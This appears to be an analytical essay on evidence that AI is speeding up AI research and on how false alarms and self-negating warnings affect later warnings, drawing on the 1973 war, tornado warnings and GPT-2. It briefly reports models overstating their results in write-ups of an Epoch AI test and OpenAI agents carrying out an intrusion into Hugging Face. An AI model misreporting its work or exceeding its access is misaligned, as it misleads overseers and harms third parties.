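The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) by METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because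 it could accelerate other developers, so readers cannot see much of the basis for METR's conclusion.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives a different kind of measurement, the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

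A loss curve can't show who or what caused this striking change. Human researchers might have found a better method, or the company might have spent much more on training. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it placed the largest effect in the future. Loss falling seven times faster also doesn't mean that useful abilities are growing seven times faster.

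By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

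A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). He may have been speaking loosely, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. The two statements could also both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady, so a steady index could coexist with a large contribution from AI.

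In a narrower test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method. This kind of contamination, which also affects benchmarks, made the test less useful within one generation of models.

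The results conflict less than they appear to. A model that can't invent a new training method may still save researchers months by writing code and running experiments, so Epoch AI's finding is about as likely whether or not AI is speeding up research. The finding is evidence against the idea that the models Epoch AI tested could replace the researchers. Google DeepMind's steady index is real evidence against a large speed-up at Google, but we can infer little from it about Anthropic. The OpenAI data show that something changed in early 2026 but don't identify the cause.

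Only METR's assessment of Anthropic bears directly on both the pace of progress and the reason for it. The new data therefore greatly strengthened the claim that some important measures of progress had sped up at two leading companies. They added less support for the claim that AI was the main cause, and many more loss curves would not help much. A company could learn more about the cause by giving similar projects to similar teams, some with the latest models and some with older ones.

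Even then, people might disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Someone who expects AI to take off can read Google's steady index as a sign of hidden help, while someone who doesn't can attribute OpenAI's falling loss to bigger computers. Both could count all the evidence from that autumn as support for their view and become more confident.

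### When everyone trusts the same source

METR produced two of the findings above, and outsiders have to rely most on its judgment when they have the least information themselves. This situation matches Handel's paradox of the trusted agency, in which an agency's good record discourages people from checking its next judgment. Wirtz mentions a related problem, the "Ultra syndrome", in which analysts rely too heavily on a secret source that has served them well. Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from deciphered enemy messages in the Second World War.

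The problem is hard to avoid because it is sensible for each person to trust the best source. Suppose three evaluators work independently. One is right nine times out of ten, and the other two are each right eight times out of ten. Anyone with time to follow only one should follow the best. But if everybody does so, they will all be wrong together one time in ten. In those cases, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the two evaluators nobody follows is right.

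Several reports can also seem to agree independently when they all rely on one source. When the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026, its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. If a newspaper reports the forecast and an official cites the newspaper, the official may seem to have three sources for a fast timeline: the estimate, the forecast and the newspaper report. A mistake in the estimate would undermine all three.

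Relying on a popular trend line carries the same risk. Suppose a planner had extended the trend from March 2024 to October 2025 into the period when, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. Progress that the planner expected to take a year would have taken about six months. If companies, governments and journalists had all used that trend line, none of them would have had a different forecast to make them doubt it.

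None of this is a reason to distrust METR in particular. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and an evaluator that merely repeated companies' claims would be unlikely to say that. But METR depended on Anthropic for access to the data, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public would see.

Handel's answer was to encourage competing interpretations through several intelligence agencies, different opinions within each agency, and devil's advocates. But separate organizations are not enough. The United States had its own intelligence services in 1973 and still relied on Israel's assessment of the armies on its borders. A second AI evaluator would likewise add little if it read the same files as METR and used the same tests. Epoch AI's experiment tells us less about the speed of research, but it is valuable partly because it rests on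 different evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the two are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

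## What do false alarms and successful warnings do to the next warning?

Even when the evidence is strong and independent, the people who must be persuaded remember earlier warnings. People who have repeatedly prepared for attacks that never came may stop preparing, which researchers call alert fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. Self-negating warnings, which lead people to prevent the attack they predict, make the problem worse because they look like false alarms and can make people trust the next warning less.

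### Israel's alert in spring 1973

By October 1973 Israel's leaders had been through at least two war scares in a year. In November 1972 the Mossad's sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for a bigger operation. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records that Zeira put the chance of Egypt trying to cross the canal at "close to zero". Prime Minister Golda Meir told her cabinet that war wasn't logical and shouldn't happen, but might. In the following weeks Israel learned that Sadat had shelved the plan for the moment.

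The second scare came in the spring of 1973. On April 24, Zeira told Meir and other ministers of warnings that Egypt and Syria might start a war within the next month, according to a protocol quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Marwan was one of the sources. Zeira thought war was unlikely, but Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat more seriously, and the army went on an alert that lasted until August.

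The book chapter *We Will be Two Ismails* calls the alert costly. Its cost is often put at about $10 million, though accounts differ, and on one reading of the official protocols, the reservists called up that spring were needed for an Independence Day parade. The army used the months to strengthen itself, so the money was not all wasted. But Zeira had been right that no attack would come.

Whether the warning was false depends on why Egypt didn't attack. If Sadat saw Israel preparing and backed off, the alert worked. Henry Kissinger, then the U.S. national security adviser, instead took credit for getting the Soviet Union to make Sadat wait until after a U.S.-Soviet summit in June. *We Will be Two Ismails* disputes this too, citing evidence that Egypt and Syria had already settled on October. In that case the alert prevented nothing, and the warning correctly predicted a war but gave the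 wrong date.

Egypt's diplomacy that year gives some support to the later date. Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, describes secret talks in February at which Sadat's envoy offered Kissinger a timetable for agreeing on the principles of peace with Israel by September. Sadat was preparing a limited war in case the offer failed. An attack in May would have cut the timetable short, although he may have wanted to keep both options open.

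The alert in spring may not fully explain the failure in October, because Egypt also tried to make Israel tired of alarms. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, writes that Egypt held its yearly exercises partly to get Israel used to troops on the canal. Two days before the attack, Egypt announced that it had released 20,000 reservists.

Kipnis rejects this explanation. He argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders and that they held back the reserves because of a political decision made long before, regardless of the intelligence. Meir said on television that evening, "We were not surprised", but a prime minister whose country has just been attacked has good reason to say so. A political decision also can't explain why military intelligence still thought war unlikely. The spring alert may have contributed to that judgment, but the conception also implied that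 war was unlikely, so fatigue is only a plausible influence on October.

On the eve of the war, Marwan told Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, that there was a 99% chance of an attack the next day, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind (The Times of Israel, *Mossad head warned*). According to Ynet (2018), Zamir passed on Marwan's idea of leaking the plan to the press, so that Egypt would know Israel was ready and might call off the attack. Israel did not try it. If it had, and Sadat had backed down, Marwan's warning would have looked like another false alarm, only months after his spring warning had come to nothing.

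### When the attacker is late

Sometimes a warning looks false only because the attacker is behind schedule. In *Strategic Warning*, Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst who specialized in the subject for three decades, cites a study of 162 attacks that had a planned date. About 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on time. A spy who always reported the planned date correctly would therefore have been wrong about the actual date almost half the time.

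The usual causes of delay were weather and administrative problems, so a missed date is little evidence that the victim's preparations deterred the attacker. The three figures also add up to 100%, so they don't count attacks that never took place. They measure how often dates slip, but not how often warnings negate themselves.

The worst case of repeated postponement was the German attack in the West in 1940, which Hitler reportedly put off 29 times. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch about nearly every planned date and about the postponements. When he gave them a week's notice of the real attack on May 10, they did not alert their forces. The Belgians had also received repeated warnings but went on general alert, so repeated false alarms don't always lead a country to ignore the next warning.

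The Dutch had misread Oster's record. Because he had reported the postponements too, they could have counted most of his earlier warnings as correct. For at least a year before the Korean War, American intelligence had received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on some particular date, and it gave the report for June 1950 no more weight than the others. By contrast, Grabo thinks this judgment was reasonable given the uncertain sources, and suspects that North Korea or the Soviet Union planted many of the reports. How much an old false alarm should count against a new warning depends on why the old one failed.

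Analysts can also avoid naming a day. In July 1945 Japan correctly concluded that the Soviet Union would be ready to attack the Japanese army in Manchuria any time after August 1. A warning like this does not become false when one date passes, but it is harder to act on. Japan still had no immediate warning when the Soviets attacked on the night of August 8.

### How a good alarm gets a bad record

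A simple example shows how much self-negation can distort an alarm's record. Suppose a threat arises in 1% of months. The alarm catches 80% of threats, and it also sounds in 5% of quiet months. In 10,000 months there will be 100 threats, of which the alarm catches 80, and 9,900 quiet months, in which it sounds 495 times. The chance that an alarm is real is

80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%.

Although the alarm is fairly accurate, most alarms are false because quiet months are much more common than threats. Suppose that attackers sometimes give up when they see that the victim has acted on the alarm.

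| Over 10,000 months | No attacker gives up | Half of those detected give up | All of those detected give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 575 | 575 | 575 |
| Alarms followed by an attack | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Alarms that look correct | 14% | 7% | 0% |
| Attacks that happen | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Attacks that had an alarm | 80% | 67% | 0% |

The alarm is equally accurate in all three columns. In the third column, it has helped prevent 80 attacks but appears never to have been right, and every attack that happens is a surprise, as in Gat's list.

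The error could change what people do. Suppose a full response always prevents the harm. At a 14% chance of harm, responding is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about seven times as great as the burden of the response. Someone who believes the apparent 7% would respond only if the harm would be more than about 14 times as great. For threats between those thresholds, they would ignore the alarm because of its past success. The table also omits the partial successes that Ikani wants analysts to recognize, such as an attack that does less damage because the victim was partly prepared.

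### Do people really stop listening?

Tornado warnings are a better test of alert fatigue than war scares, because there are thousands of them and taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado strikes. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. However, the areas may have differed in ways the study did not control for.

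Survey results are less consistent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), who surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people would protect themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely to protect themselves.

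Both surveys found that people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate where they lived. If false alarms do make people careless, it is probably not because people consciously count them. The evidence suggests that the cry-wolf effect is real in some settings but that officials shouldn't assume it. This evidence is a weak guide to AI, where warnings are rarer and may take years to prove right or wrong.

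### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

The best-known candidate for a false alarm in AI is OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The company held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and disinformation. Critics accused it of hype. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and released their own copy.

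GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the warning was probably premature. But OpenAI had warned of a possible harm without predicting it for that year. People later used stronger models for spam and propaganda, so the case partly resembles the late attacks Grabo describes.

It is harder to say whether the GPT-2 episode made anyone less attentive to later warnings. Critics who cite GPT-2 when dismissing a new warning might have dismissed it anyway. Public concern about AI has grown a great deal since 2019, but so have AI capabilities, and concern might have grown faster without the early alarm. A better test would compare how people responded to a later warning with equally good evidence, depending on whether they had followed the GPT-2 dispute, with the two groups otherwise similar. OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra in August 2026 would have been a good occasion for such a test.

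Incidents that cause little harm are also easy to dismiss. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA discusses the intrusion into Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI did not realize for several days that its agents were responsible. The article proposes a weekly government council to consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signals and what to do if it is true.

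Such a council could notice connections that separate agencies miss. But it would also produce about 50 alarming scenarios a year, most of which would not happen, and its readers might soon treat them as routine. The proposal partly guards against this by having each assessment set out the evidence for and against every scenario. The council would also need to review its old scenarios and record what happened.

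### Capabilities and harms

A warning that AI will cause harm can negate itself, because it can prompt better defenses that prevent the harm. But once a company has trained a model that can find flaws in software, the model keeps that ability even if banks and hospitals improve their defenses. Similarly, a tornado warning can prevent casualties but not the tornado. A correct warning that a capability is coming should therefore usually prove correct in public, unless the developer decides not to train the model or keeps it secret.

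A warning about capabilities can help fulfill itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. They give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecaster who warns that powerful AI is close may persuade investors as well as regulators.

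It can be hard to tell whether a warning that AI could help people make biological weapons was a false alarm or a success. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4, including filters to block help with such weapons. The company had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make one, but it could not rule this out. If no attack follows, waiting longer will not show whether the safeguards worked, the model was never useful enough, or nobody tried.

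An experiment can at least test whether the models are useful. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks covered the main steps in producing a virus from genetic material. Four people with AI (about 5%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (about 7%). Those with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the largest gain, in growing cells (69% compared with 55%), was just short of statistical significance.

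This is evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also provides little evidence about how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. Some will nonetheless take the result as a sign that Anthropic's precautions were a false alarm.

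The study also can't settle the matter for later models, because participants did the work in the summer of 2025 and newer models were already available when the results came out in February 2026. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the company's threshold for help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 precautions may well have been early, but they gave the company more than a year to try out the filters before it had stronger reasons to need them.

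### Preparing without a reliable alarm

In 1977, Handel advised armies to assume that the alarm might fail. They should base their plans, deployment and mobilization system on having no warning time, keep many contingency plans, and practice fighting after a surprise. For AI, this would mean building some defenses before anyone knows when a dangerous capability will arrive. For example, a hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack will benefit whether the attacker is an AI agent or an ordinary criminal. But such preparation is expensive, and nobody can prepare for every threat.

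Handel also advised states to mobilize when in doubt, even at high cost. This advice is hard to reconcile with his warning about alert fatigue, because a state that mobilizes at every doubt will have many false alarms, and he did not explain how tired soldiers and taxpayers could stay alert through them.

The criteria he wanted for telling real alarms from false ones are hard to agree on, even in a calm meeting. Copple recalls a planning session in which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. The criteria may also be wrong. By Copple's account, Israel's conception served as an informal checklist and led Zeira to watch Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign that Egypt had decided not to launch.

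Copple advises planning for ambiguous warnings instead of waiting for certainty. The natural way to do this is with graded responses, taking small steps on weak evidence and large ones on strong evidence. In the example above, a 14% chance of a real threat might not justify a full mobilization, but it would easily justify a step that cost a tenth as much and did half as much good. A false alarm is also easier to forgive when the response was small. But a small step may be too little, as was Israel's alert of October 5, 1973, which left the reserves at home.

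Companies can also act before they observe the danger. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company either observes or expects such acceleration. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Such a rule gives companies more time to respond, which matters most when progress is fast.

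Such a threshold is harder for outsiders to check, because the company's expectations rest largely on private information, although METR's findings about Anthropic offer some independent support. If the expected models arrive late, people could also easily mistake the threshold for a false alarm. Anthropic could reduce both problems by publishing a dated forecast that others can later compare with what happened.

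A stricter approach would tie each threshold to an automatic response, so that tired or reluctant officials could not ignore it. Sarma and colleagues advise caution about these "trip wires". They note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their importance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

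They would still set concrete triggers, but these would prompt a reassessment. For example, officials would have to revisit plans that assume slow progress if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI had automated more than half of AI research. This is sensible for most policies, since a mistaken trigger then leads only to an unnecessary review. But a government that has grown tired of warnings can hold a review and do nothing. For the few dangers that could do great damage within days, the case is stronger for agreeing beforehand on some immediate, reversible steps, such as restricting access to a model during the review.
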